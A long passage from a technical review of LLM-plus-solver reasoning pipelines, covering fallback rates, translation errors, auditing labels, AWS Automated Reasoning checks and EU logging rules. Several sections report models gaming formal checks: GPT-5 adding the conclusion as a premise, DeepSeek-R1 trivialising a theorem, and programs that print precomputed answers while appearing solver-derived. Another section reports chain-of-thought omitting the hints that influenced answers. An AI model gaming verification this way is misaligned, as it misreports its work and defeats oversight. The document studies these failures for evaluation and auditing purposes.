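| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.43 | 98.66 | 100.00 | 99.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.40 | 98.66 | 99.67 | 98.67 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96.87 | 98.61 | 100.00 | 99.33 |
| GPT-5 | 98.60 | 98.66 | 100.00 | 99.56 |

On PrOntoQA, chain-of-thought and the solver both scored 100% with all four models. The solver changed average accuracy across the three benchmarks by between −0.25 and +0.63 points. Its largest advantage, 2.23 points with Gemini on ProofWriter, fell to 1.33 when the chain-of-thought prompt included worked examples, as the solver prompt does. With worked examples, GPT-5 scored 99.57% on ProofWriter using chain-of-thought, higher than its solver score.

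These scores also limit how often translation can have failed. A guess among three options is wrong two thirds of the time. The solver route was wrong on about 1.3% of ProofWriter problems, so even if every error came from a guess, at most about 2% of translations failed. A similar calculation gives at most about 2% on LogicalDeduction and practically none on PrOntoQA. Replacing the guesses with chain-of-thought would have added little more than one point of accuracy at best.

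The choice of fallback policy hardly affects accuracy for these models and benchmarks. In 2023, Logic-LM's translations with GPT-4 ran on nearly all of these problems, but about a fifth of the solver's ProofWriter answers were wrong. The newer models' solver and chain-of-thought answers are both almost always right.

### The same model in different pipelines

Smaller models give a less tidy picture. These are further results from Wang and colleagues, again with one attempt and a random guess after a failure:

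| Model | LogicalDeduction, chain-of-thought → solver (%) | ProofWriter, chain-of-thought → solver (%) | PrOntoQA, chain-of-thought → solver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 86.3 → 96.0 | 90.2 → 95.0 | 95.6 → 97.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 89.0 → 80.7 | 80.5 → 88.8 | 98.8 → 89.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.0 → 74.0 | 98.8 → 45.0 | 99.6 → 59.0 |

GPT-5-nano scores 54 points lower on ProofWriter and 41 points lower on PrOntoQA when it uses the solver. If every translation that ran gave the right answer and every other problem got a random guess, its score of 45.0% on ProofWriter, which has three answer options, would mean that about 82% of translations failed. Its score of 59.0% on PrOntoQA, which has two options, would give about the same failure rate. This close agreement suggests that failed translations explain most of the loss, though the scores alone cannot prove it.

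On that reading, falling back to chain-of-thought would have brought GPT-5-nano to about 99% accuracy on both benchmarks. The solver route would have looked excellent even though the solver answered fewer than one problem in five.

The same model produced far better translations in a different pipeline. Canoğlu and Qara had GPT-5 Nano translate whole problems into first-order logic for Prover9, with one retry if the result was unusable. This pipeline scored 99.1% on their sample of ProofWriter and 100% on PrOntoQA. The difference between the two studies clearly wasn't due to a lack of logical ability in the model, but they used different target languages, prompts, parsers and retry policies, so we can't tell which of these caused it.

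Execution rates depend on the prompt and parser as well as the model, so a rate measured in one system is a poor guide to the rate in another. Results from 2023 already suggested this. On nearly the same set of FOLIO problems, and with the same prover, translations failed more often in Logic-LM than in LINC, both with GPT-4 (20% against 13%) and with GPT-3.5 (33% against 24%).

Newer models can also fail by departing from the requested output format, a problem that has little to do with formal grammar. When Canoğlu and Qara gave Logic-LM's original prompts to recent models, the models often answered the question directly or added explanations, and the old parser could not read the output. The system worked only after they added instructions such as "Do not explain your reasoning." Wang and colleagues saw an extreme case in the 1.5-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, which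 kept trying to solve the problems in prose when the prompt asked for formulas and had execution rates close to zero.

A system with fallback would discard such an output as unparseable and ask the same model to reason in prose again. The fallback rate would be near 100%, and the result would be ordinary chain-of-thought using twice the compute. With the 8-billion-parameter model, even the fallback would be unreliable on PrOntoQA, because the model's chain-of-thought there often turned into gibberish.

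Canoğlu and Qara describe the older systems' execution rates on their five models in general terms. Translations by Logic-LM and CLOVER ran less often on FOLIO and ProofWriter, while LINC's ran more consistently. This did not make LINC more accurate, and it had the lowest accuracy of the three on ProverQA.

Their accuracy figures help estimate how often a translation runs but produces a wrong answer, an error that fallback cannot catch. With GPT-5 Nano on ProofWriter, Logic-LM with fallback scored 78.7% and chain-of-thought scored 96.0%. If the fallback prompt works as well as the chain-of-thought baseline, fallback can account for at most 4 points of Logic-LM's 21.3% error rate. The remaining errors, on at least 17% of the problems, would then come from translations that ran and produced a wrong answer, although chain-of-thought would have got nearly all of these problems right.

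In Hybrid Reasoning, Canoğlu and Qara's own method, a formula that fails to run only removes one step from the proof, and the system continues without recording a fallback. Its tiny fallback rate is therefore not comparable with Logic-LM's.

### Longer chains of reasoning

Fallback accuracy near 100% is a feature of short problems. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA need at most five steps. Wang and colleagues generated longer problems with the method behind ProverQA, and both routes got worse as the number of steps grew:

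| Reasoning steps | Chain-of-thought (%) | Solver (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 0.7 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 0.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 5.3 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 8.3 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 | 14.3 |

On problems with five steps, chain-of-thought is almost as accurate as formal solving. On problems with 14 or more steps, falling back to chain-of-thought loses about one in seven of the answers that formal solving would get right. Irrelevant material also widens the gap, but less. As Wang and colleagues added more distracting rules and facts to problems of six to nine steps, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.0% with chain-of-thought and from 86.7% to 83.7% with the solver.

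The solver's lead may be smaller on ordinary text. A program built each problem from a formal skeleton before a language model put it into words, so the problems suit a solver. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the lead as an upper bound. However, their solver route guesses when a translation fails, so a better fallback would raise its scores and widen the lead.

On long problems, the reliability of a fallback answer also depends on which answer it is. At 14 to 17 steps, chain-of-thought was right on 94% of problems whose correct answer was "uncertain", 43% where it was "true" and 29% where it was "false". In Canoğlu and Qara's tests, models that missed a true or false answer nearly always answered "uncertain" instead. If the same happened here, an answer of "uncertain" would be right only about half the time at this length. A system could reasonably trust a fallback answer of "true" or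 "false" more than one of "uncertain", a difference that overall fallback accuracy doesn't show.

### Mathematics

Some recent systems in mathematics use fallbacks other than chain-of-thought when a check fails. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in which each call to a language model carries a formal contract that the output must satisfy. The system samples up to five outputs and returns one that passes the contract's check. If none passes, it runs a fallback program that a verifier has already proved always satisfies the contract.

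Falling back to chain-of-thought loses the formal guarantee but keeps a fair chance of the right answer. SEVerA falls back to a verified program, which keeps the guarantee, but meeting the contract may do little to ensure a correct answer. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems whose answers are symbolic expressions, the contract requires only a grammatically valid expression, so a fallback program could meet it by always returning the same one.

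Banerjee and colleagues tested the system on GSM-Symbolic with Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Correct (%) | Invalid expression (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 38.3 | 10.6 |
| CRANE, which restricts the model's output to the grammar | 44.7 | 2.1 |
| SEVerA | 53.2 | 0.0 |
| SEVerA with further training of the model | 66.0 | 0.0 |

The test set was small. These percentages all fit a total of 47 problems, so CRANE's 2.1% is one invalid expression and the unaided model's 10.6% is five.

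Fallback cannot explain SEVerA's whole gain. Even if it had replaced all five of the unaided model's invalid expressions with correct ones, accuracy would have risen only from 38.3% to 48.9%. The rest must come from better prompting and retries. Training added another 12.8 points, which Banerjee and colleagues attribute partly to more outputs passing the check on the first attempt, reducing the need for fallback.

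*Orchestrating Workflows with Declarative Deterministic—Probabilistic Composition* (Gong, 2026) gives failure rates for symbolic mathematics. It introduces SPL, a language for workflows that send some steps to a language model and others to a mathematics program such as SymPy or SageMath. Gong tested ten models on 20 problems, running each problem three times with the mathematics program and three times with the language model alone.

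With the mathematics program, reportedly 82% to 93% of answers were machine-verified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 85%, and the much smaller gemma4:e2b reached 93%. If every unverified answer had gone to fallback, the fallback rate would have been 7% to 18%. That range cannot cover all ten models, because Gong also reports that some models scored 100% alone but could score 0% with the program. They could not break a problem into the structured steps it needs.

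Most failures occurred when the mathematics program rejected an expression, and fewer came from outputs in the wrong format. The success rate was 78% with SymPy and 54% with SageMath. Retrying a rejected expression in the other program might resolve some of these failures without fallback.

When a model worked alone, Gong recorded whether it produced an answer but did not check the mathematics. A score of 100% therefore means only that the model always answered, and the experiment does not measure how accurate fallback would be. Checking the model's answers to the problems where the mathematics program failed would provide that measurement.

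## Whether a program that runs shows that the solver did the reasoning

In 2023, Pan and colleagues tested Logic-LM with GPT-4 on 500 PrOntoQA problems. Every program ran, so Logic-LM never used the fallback, but its accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 98.8% for chain-of-thought. That is 84 errors compared with about six. The solver, Pyke, applies its rules mechanically, so nearly all of Logic-LM's errors must have come from translating the problems into programs.

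Pan and colleagues published the programs that GPT-4 wrote. In one run of twelve, four contain mistakes, and in three of those the mistake can change the answer. One of the three problems asks whether Alex is wooden. The rules imply that Alex is not wooden, so the right answer is "false". GPT-4 translated every rule correctly but wrote the query as `Wooden(Alex, False)`, which means that Alex is not wooden. Pyke can prove that, so the answer comes out as "true". A second program reverses its query in the same way. Both queries state the fact that follows from the rules, so GPT-4 may have written the conclusion in place of the question. It may also have copied the form of a worked example in the prompt, whose query was `Shy(Alex, False)`.

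In the third program, GPT-4 wrote a rule about jompuses as a rule about dumpuses. The program then proves that a creature called Fae is both happy and not happy. A check for contradictions would have caught this mistake, but not the two reversed queries.

### What "uncertain" can hide

The program about Fae and the fourth faulty program each use two names for one class, `Tumpus` and `Tumpuses`, and Pyke treats the names as unrelated. This does no harm here because neither chain of reasoning has to pass through that class. A chain that did would have stopped there, and Pyke could have proved neither answer.

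PrOntoQA has only two answer options, so a system must still choose one when the chain of inference breaks. On benchmarks with a third option, the prover returns "uncertain", which doesn't trigger fallback because it looks like any other answer. That verdict is correct for the formulas, whether the original problem leaves the question open or the translation lost information needed to answer it. In LINC, unstated facts and run-together predicates caused such losses. Pan and colleagues describe a similar case in which GPT-4 wrote `WildTurkey(eastern)` instead of defining a predicate for Eastern wild turkeys. The formula is grammatical, but it makes "eastern" the name of a single turkey, so it does not connect with later statements about particular birds.

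*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested a newer model, GPT-5, which translated problems into Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and wrote the proofs itself. On FOLIO, 98% of its files compiled, and 85% of those gave the right answer. The published rates imply about 88 wrong answers over three runs. In 67 of them, GPT-5 answered "uncertain" although the text settled the question. On a second benchmark, Multi-LogiEval, 79 of about 83 errors were of this kind. In some of these cases, GPT-5 may have failed to find a proof that existed.

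About 74% of "uncertain" answers on FOLIO were correct. In the 2023 tests of LINC, a little over half were. A system that treated every "uncertain" answer as a failure would therefore discard many correct answers.

Lean can also accept a proof when the model has filled a gap in the premises during translation. One FOLIO problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most in the last summer Olympics. A careful translation represents Tokyo and the last summer Olympics separately, and no formula connects them. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, identical to the conclusion, after writing in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. Lean accepted the proof, and the answer was correct.

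GPT-5 treated the place and the event as separate, could not prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion to the premises. It still answered "uncertain" in this case. The experiment had two stages, and the formulas were not supposed to change in the second. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, the new premise was the conclusion itself. Lean accepts such a proof because any statement follows from itself. On problems where GPT-5 added premises in only some runs, those runs took more attempts than the others (2.06 on average, against 1.31), so repeated error messages may encourage GPT-5 to add premises.

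When the models wrote formulas and proof together, *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* found no sign of systematic cheating, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. But the model that judged the translations missed some unfaithful ones, including DeepSeek-R1's version of the medal problem.

### Answers worked out before the program

A program can also run without contributing anything, because the language model has already solved the problem and the program only prints the result. Many current models write a long passage of reasoning, called a trace, before they write any code. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) searched these traces for places where the model does the solver's job. They count a passage as solver-like if it assigns, tests or rules out values for the problem's unknowns, but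 not if it only restates the constraints or plans the code.

They collected 2,000 traces and programs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The problems were calendar scheduling, planning a day of meetings in different places, logic-grid puzzles and stacking blocks. Some programs were in Python, where the model has to design the search. The others used Z3 or, for stacking blocks, the planning language PDDL, both of which leave the search to a solver. The Python and Z3 prompts told the model to let the program solve the problem.

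Another model, Gemma 4 31B, labelled each paragraph of each trace as solver-like or not. It then extracted any complete answer from the solver-like paragraphs and judged whether the program computed its own answer or took it from the trace. Scripts compared the two answers and checked them against the problem's constraints. Gemma agreed with a human's blind labels on 103 of 110 paragraphs. A human agreed with Gemma on 38 of 40 programs, but had seen Gemma's evidence for at least some of them. The samples are small, and one person wrote all the human labels.

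Solver-like passages appeared in 85% of traces and took up 24% of the reasoning tokens. In 77% of all traces, these passages contained a complete answer. On meeting planning, the largest third of problems had nearly three times as much solver-like text as the smallest third, although a solver should save the most work on large problems.

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took some or all of the answer from the trace. The last column below covers cases where the trace's answer was wrong and a script could check it.

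| How the program reached its answer | Programs | Correct despite a wrong answer in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Printed an answer it did not compute | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Computed the answer with some decisions fixed in advance | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Searched in a way chosen to reach the trace's answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Searched independently | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

Of the 47 programs that only printed an answer, 40 came from GPT-OSS on meeting planning in Python, so this behavior may be specific to one model on one task. A script could check 45 of the 47, and 19 of those printed a wrong answer. The other 26 printed the right answer and passed every test of their output.

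Even an independent search only weakly confirms the trace. In 37 of the 84 cases in the last row, the program printed the same wrong answer as the trace. The model may have misread the problem once and repeated the misreading in both the trace and the program.

### Effects on accuracy and what reduces the behaviour

Amonkar and colleagues found no detectable link between the amount of solver-like reasoning and accuracy. They compared different attempts at the same problem, since hard problems could cause both more reasoning and more errors. When the share of solver-like text in a trace was ten percentage points higher, accuracy was 0.7 points higher on average (95% interval −1.1 to +2.2). Programs that took answers from the trace were no less accurate on average, but the interval for the difference is wide, from −9 to +7 points.

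Traces with no solver-like reasoning scored 9 points lower, mostly because their programs failed to run more often (25%, against 12% for the other traces). Working through a problem may therefore help a model write code that runs. If the program still crashes, the trace may already contain an answer, which a system could use as the fallback without calling the model again.

The researchers then tried to stop the behaviour in three ways:

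- Two versions of a warning in the prompt reduced the solver-like share of the trace by about a quarter and left accuracy unchanged. GPT-OSS's 40 printed answers on meeting planning fell to none with one warning and one with the other. Programs that fixed only some decisions in advance went from 11 to 15 and 7, so the first warning may have moved some of the copying to a less visible place.
- Giving the model five problems at once cut solver-like tokens per problem by 62%, but it cut all reasoning by nearly as much. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points.
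- Replacing names, times and places with placeholders, and supplying the real values only when the program ran, cut solver-like tokens by 97%. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be chance (−0.5 to +5.9).

Placeholders also show where the answer came from, because the model cannot write an answer into the program if that answer depends on values it never saw. But they only suit problems whose data can be separated cleanly from their structure, such as the scheduling and meeting planning problems Amonkar and colleagues used them for. They don't suit logic puzzles written as prose, where the wording is most of the problem. With placeholders, Qwen also needed 54% more reasoning per problem, while GPT-OSS needed 31% less.

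The source of an answer matters even if average accuracy stays the same, because people rely on a solver for more than accuracy. The meeting problems ask for a schedule that includes as many friends as possible. A program that searches every order of visits can show that no better schedule exists under its constraints. If the model already chose the order in its trace, the program can at most find the best schedule for that order. It may print the same schedule as the full search, but it hasn't shown that no other order gives a better one.

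The fallback rate, too, misses cases where the program prints an answer the model reached by ordinary chain-of-thought. The program runs successfully, so the system counts the answer as a solver result. Outsiders cannot measure how often this happens with Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini, because their providers release at most a summary of the reasoning trace.

### Checking translations against a grammar

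*FOL-Proof* describes a way to catch mistranslations that run. It derives its own formulas from each English sentence by fixed rules and compares the language model's formula with them. The steps are:

1. Check that the model's formula is well formed, with no unbound variables or inconsistent numbers of arguments.
2. Parse the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-written grammar. An ambiguous sentence gets several parses.
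3. List the possible scopes of words such as "every", "some" and "not". "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read one of their own.
4. Turn each reading into a formula by fixed rules.
5. Use Z3 to test whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to any of these readings.

The system certifies the translation if one reading matches. It rejects the translation if it has searched all the readings it supports and none match. It abstains if the grammar fails or the search runs out of time. The verdict doesn't use a language model, though one helped write the conversion rules for each benchmark.

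The tests included translations by three small open models from 2024: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. RuleTaker is a benchmark similar to ProofWriter, and LongFaithCheck is a new set of long sentences that the researchers wrote to be difficult. The first column of figures below, calculated from the published accuracies, shows how many wrong translations the check in step 1 catches by itself. That check detects roughly the same errors that make a solver crash.

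| Benchmark | Wrong translations caught by the check of form (%) | Wrong translations caught by FOL-Proof (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 98.7 |
| LongFaithCheck | 56 | 99.6 |
| RuleTaker | 60 | 100 |
| ProofWriter | 78 | 100 |

The check of form did worst on PrOntoQA, the benchmark where Logic-LM's programs always ran.

A translation can match a legitimate reading of a sentence and still miss what the writer meant. FOL-Proof's few misses were on ambiguous sentences. All 42 on PrOntoQA had the form "As are not B", which people read as "no A is B". The grammar also allows "not every A is B", and the system certified that weaker reading.

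These rates are for simple English, and the ProofWriter row covers only sentences that the system's rules support. When the researchers gave the system correct translations of all 8,049 distinct ProofWriter sentences, it certified 78% and abstained on the rest. The rules do not cover unrestricted relative clauses, words such as "may" and "must", or pronouns that refer back to other sentences. The tests did not include FOLIO or AR-LSAT, which use more natural language. Certification also does not add facts that the text leaves unstated. Every sentence about Harry and his book could be certified, and the prover would still lack the fact that Harry is a person.

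The researchers then had a reasoning program answer questions from the translations. Each cell shows the percentage of questions the program answered, then the percentage of those answers that were right.

| Policy | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the first translation that runs | 89.8 / 85.2 | 96.5 / 88.4 | 51.9 / 98.6 |
| Answer only if every sentence is certified | 25.5 / 100 | 70.2 / 100 | 56.7 / 100 |
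| Prefer certified translations, otherwise use any that run | 89.8 / 88.0 | 96.6 / 96.1 | 87.4 / 100 |

When every sentence in a problem was certified, every answer was right. But a single uncertified sentence blocks the whole problem, which left three quarters of the ProofWriter questions unanswered. On the blocked questions, the first translation that ran still gave the right answer 82% of the time on ProofWriter, 83% on RuleTaker and 99% on PrOntoQA. These three percentages come from subtracting the fully certified questions from the totals.

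### Choosing a trigger

Suppose a trigger flags some problems and the system answers those by chain-of-thought. Let *a* be the share of flagged problems on which the solver route already had the right answer, and let *q* be the accuracy of chain-of-thought on the same problems. The change in right answers per flagged problem is

*q* − *a*.

After a crash there is no solver answer, so the solver's accuracy on the flagged questions, *a*, is zero and fallback cannot lower accuracy. Any other trigger sometimes flags a right answer, so switching helps only if the fallback's accuracy on the flagged questions, *q*, is higher than *a*. If FOL-Proof's missing certificates triggered fallback, chain-of-thought would have to answer more than 82% of the flagged ProofWriter questions correctly to improve accuracy. The small models in that study might well fall short of this, but the strongest current models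 score above 96% on a version of the same benchmark.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Right answers it may discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Formulas that the solver cannot run | Every mistranslation that runs | None |
| Contradiction | Mistakes that clash with another formula, as in the dog problem | Mistakes that fit the other formulas, such as a reversed query | Few, mostly lucky ones |
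| Several solutions | Missing or weak constraints, as in Draft-and-Prune's uniqueness test | Mistakes that leave exactly one wrong answer | Lucky ones, and all answers to questions that really have several |
| Disagreement between samples | Mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next | Mistakes that the model makes every time | Some, when the first answer was right |
| Failed translation check | Changes in the meaning of a single sentence | Unstated facts and unintended readings | Many, if the check covers little of the language |

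Disagreement is the most flexible of these triggers because it needs no formal account of what went wrong. The system in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) takes five votes from three model families on whether a short argument is valid, and calls the Z3 solver when the votes split three to two. Close votes coincided unusually often with errors in which an argument's content had influenced the models' judgement of its logic, whereas Z3 ignores content.

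*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested for a stricter kind of disagreement by asking a model to prove a conclusion and, in a separate run, its negation. If both proofs succeed, at least one translation must be wrong, unless the premises contradict each other. Both succeeded on 7 to 11 of 203 FOLIO problems, depending on the model and the prompt. Most of those problems had contradictory premises or a wrong label, and at most four had neither. The test finds faulty questions as well as faulty translations, but it requires twice as many runs.

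The crash trigger needs no extra computation because the solver already reports the error. It also never discards a usable solver result, so it is a sensible default when the designer does not know how accurate chain-of-thought will be on the flagged problems. Checks for contradictions and for several solutions need only a few more solver calls, and the answers they discard are mostly lucky guesses. The other two triggers need more computation or a special grammar, and they are worth using only when chain-of-thought is strong.

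Falling back to free-form reasoning only when a program crashes becomes less useful as models write code that crashes less often. GPT-5's Lean files for Multi-LogiEval compiled 99% of the time, but only 72% of those that compiled gave the right answer. Falling back after every failed compilation could have added about one percentage point to accuracy.

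## How fallback answers should be labelled for auditors

An answer to the dog problem looks the same whether Z3 derived it or a language model reasoned it out in prose. A later reviewer, such as a regulator, a customer's lawyer or one of the developer's own testers, therefore needs to be told which route produced the answer, why the solver route failed if it did, and what guarantee the answer has.

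A record should store whether the solver or the fallback produced an answer separately from what guarantee the answer has, because the first does not determine the second. A solver answer has no useful guarantee if the formulas contradict each other. Fallback answers can have guarantees, as in SEVerA, where Banerjee and colleagues use a fallback program that provably satisfies the output contract.

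An auditor who knows the cause of a failure knows where to look. A missing bracket points to an error in the translation. A contradiction may also come from a bad translation, but sometimes the supplied facts are inconsistent, for example when an applicant gives two different incomes. A model using chain-of-thought might pick one income, and an auditor who sees only the final answer would not learn of the conflict.

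### Two labels or several grades

The simplest scheme labels each answer "solver" or "fallback", depending on which branch of the code returned it. The system can add the label automatically, with no need for judgement, and anyone can count the labels to get the fallback rate.

The labels "solver" and "fallback" each cover very different answers. "Solver" includes proofs from faithful translations, proofs from mistranslations, and programs that only print an answer the model had already worked out. "Fallback" includes careful reasoning by a strong model and, in some evaluations, a random guess. Hybrid Reasoning fits neither label well, since the language model usually gives the verdict and the prover confirms some of the steps.

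A graded label sorts answers by how many checks they passed, which helps a reviewer with limited time decide what to read first. What a grade means depends on the check and the task. With instantiation-based formalization, for example, GPT-4's unverified answers were far more reliable on PrOntoQA than on AR-LSAT. Readers may also mistake the top grade for proof that the answer is true.

A log should store the facts needed to calculate an answer's reliability grade later, including the route that produced the answer, what triggered the fallback and the result of every check. The grade is worth showing only where someone has measured how accurate the answers at each level are.

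### Validation status as a grade

Canoğlu and Qara made that measurement for Hybrid Reasoning. They gave each answer a validation status based on whether Prover9 confirmed all, part, or none of the model's proof. A fourth status, "empty tree", covers answers for which the model wrote no steps. The table gives the accuracy of the models' verdicts before any repair, pooled over five models. The paper plots the two lowest levels.

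| Benchmark | All steps confirmed (%) | Some steps confirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 87.4 | 78.5 |
| ProofWriter | 91.3 | 65.5 |
| ProverQA | 65.3 | 57.1 |

Verdicts were more often correct when the proof was fully confirmed, on all three benchmarks, and the system can calculate a proof's confirmation status without access to the right answer. But verdicts with fully confirmed proofs on ProverQA were correct less often than verdicts with partly confirmed proofs on FOLIO. Auditors can therefore use the status to rank answers within one task, but they need test data from that task to read it as a probability.

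Models score low on ProverQA because they often stop a proof too early. When they wrongly answered "uncertain", Prover9 had confirmed every step in 71% of the proofs, close to the 75% for correct "true" and "false" answers. The unfinished proofs averaged 4.9 steps, compared with 8.7 for the correct ones. Confirming every step therefore does little to support an answer of "uncertain", because a list of valid steps cannot show that no proof exists.

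Labels on single steps can mislead too. In one FOLIO problem, DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned that Subway must appear in Yelp's recommendations because its rating is above 9. Prover9 rejected that step because no premise states that Subway is a restaurant. It then accepted two later steps that depended on the rejected one, because it checks only whether each step follows from the supports cited for it. On FOLIO, 12.8% of accepted steps cited a support that had failed. A stricter label would count a step as confirmed only if every support it relies on, directly or indirectly, had also passed.

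The checks are most useful for finding confident mistakes. Of the 3,085 predictions on these three benchmarks, only 83 were wrong answers of "true" or "false", and 58 of those had no validated link between the proof and the verdict. In one of these 58, the premises put Beijing in northern China, and the model concluded that "Beijing is located in southern China" is false. Prover9 rejected the last step because no premise states that a city cannot be in both. The benchmark's label is "uncertain", which many readers would dispute, but an auditor can see from the missing link exactly which assumption the model made.

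Canoğlu and Qara also ran Prover9 on the models' "true" and "false" verdicts across all four of their benchmarks, and it proved 2,412 of 2,500 (96%). A system could run the same test just to label the answers, without letting the prover overrule any. A reviewer could then start with the 88 answers that had no proof.

The system has to check that the formulas are consistent before it labels an answer "proved". In Hybrid Reasoning's last stage, contradictory formulas produced 41 wrong answers and 28 right ones. Those 28 were right only because the system tries to prove "true" first and "true" happened to be correct. Rejecting all of these changes would lower accuracy on ProverQA by 1.5 points. A developer who wants those points can keep the answers but should label them as unproved.

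### What written reasoning leaves out

A fallback answer usually comes with the model's chain-of-thought, which an auditor may take as an account of how the model reached the answer. Researchers test such accounts by planting hints. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is a line added to a multiple-choice question, saying that a Stanford professor favors a particular option. The researchers choose an option that the model did not pick without the hint. If the model switches to it, the hint evidently affected the answer, and a second language model judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges this.

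*Lie to Me* (2026) found that how often reasoning models acknowledge such hints varies widely between model families. Every family acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. The models also tended to mention a hint in their thinking but leave it out of the answer the user sees. Several left it out almost every time.

Researchers disagree about what these omissions mean. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain-of-thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short explanation always omits some influences, but it can still describe the others correctly. Even an auditor who accepts that argument cannot conclude that a factor played no part just because the text doesn't mention it.

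A fallback label should state that the model wrote the attached reasoning, without presenting that reasoning as the cause of the answer. The log should keep the full fallback prompt and the final text, along with the model's thinking when the provider releases it. If the prompt includes the failed formulas or an answer from an earlier attempt, these may act as hints to the model. Logic-LM avoids this by starting again from the problem's original wording.

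### The labels in Amazon's product

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product, Automated Reasoning checks, with more detailed labels than most research systems have. It tests answers that a language model has already written. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the product turns it into formal rules. Several language models then translate each question and answer into formulas, and a solver compares the formulas with the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* defines seven results:

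| Result | Meaning | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules prove the translated claims | Give the answer and log the proof |
| INVALID | The claims contradict the rules | Rewrite or block the answer |
| SATISFIABLE | The claims are true under some conditions and false under others | Add the missing conditions or ask the user |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The stated facts or the rules contradict each other | Look for the contradiction in the input, then in the rules |
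| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translating models disagreed | Ask the user, or define the terms better |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The input exceeds the processing limits | Shorten the input or simplify the rules |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the input has no translation | Find the untranslated parts and add the missing concepts |

The last four labels distinguish between failures that a research system might record as a single error. Each failure has a different remedy, which is the main reason to record the cause.

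The product also gives each translation a confidence score, which is the share of models whose translations are logically equivalent. The company sets a minimum score. The product marks any translation below that score as ambiguous and gives no verdict, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. A score of 1.0 means only that the models agree, and they may all have misread the sentence in the same way.

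Even a VALID result covers only the claims that the product translated. In an example from the documentation, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the result may be VALID. The product will probably list the fake note as untranslated, and the documentation tells developers to treat such content as a warning.

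Sample code in AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* can hide the fact that part of an answer went unchecked. The code reduces several findings to one by choosing the most severe, but it ranks NO_TRANSLATIONS as less severe than VALID. It therefore labels an answer VALID when one claim was proved and another was never translated. A developer who stores only this overall result keeps no record of the unchecked claim.

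The checks can also fail to run. If a developer sends a request without the right tags, the user still gets an answer and no error appears. The only trace is a usage counter that reads 0. The system should therefore have a separate "Not checked" label and apply it by default until a check has finished.

AWS's advertising is less careful than its documentation. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (AWS, 2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses and "provable assurance" in the same sentence. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (AWS, 2026) repeats the 99% figure. The technical pages state that the translation step uses language models and may contain errors, and that only the solver step is mathematically sound. A proof about the formulas is compatible with a 99% success rate for the whole product,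 but that rate is a measurement, and "up to" makes it the best case.

Readers may also take "verified" to mean "true". The label "follows from the formulas below" is clumsier but accurate. A company could test its wording by showing reviewers the same set of right and wrong answers with and without the label, then comparing how many wrong answers they accept in each case.

### What EU law requires

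The European Union's AI Act will require logs from some of these systems. A high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*).

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use rather than its method. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. A program that solves logic puzzles would not be high-risk when used for fun, but it might be if a bank used it to assess loan applications.

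These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not mention solvers or fallback. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*, it lists specific log entries only for remote biometric identification. Other high-risk systems need a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". A switch from a proof to unchecked prose seems relevant to monitoring a system's operation, so a cautious provider would log it, but the article leaves unclear whether the provider must. Technical standards may eventually clarify this, but by October 2026 only one of the planned harmonised standards for high-risk systems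 had appeared, and it covers quality management.

Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a draft guide to the law by the company BAUER GROUP. Many disputes over a loan or a job start later than that, so an organisation that expects them has reason to keep its logs longer.

Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. They include telling people when they are interacting with AI. That notice does not help an auditor tell solver answers from fallback answers, because the user is dealing with an AI system in both cases.

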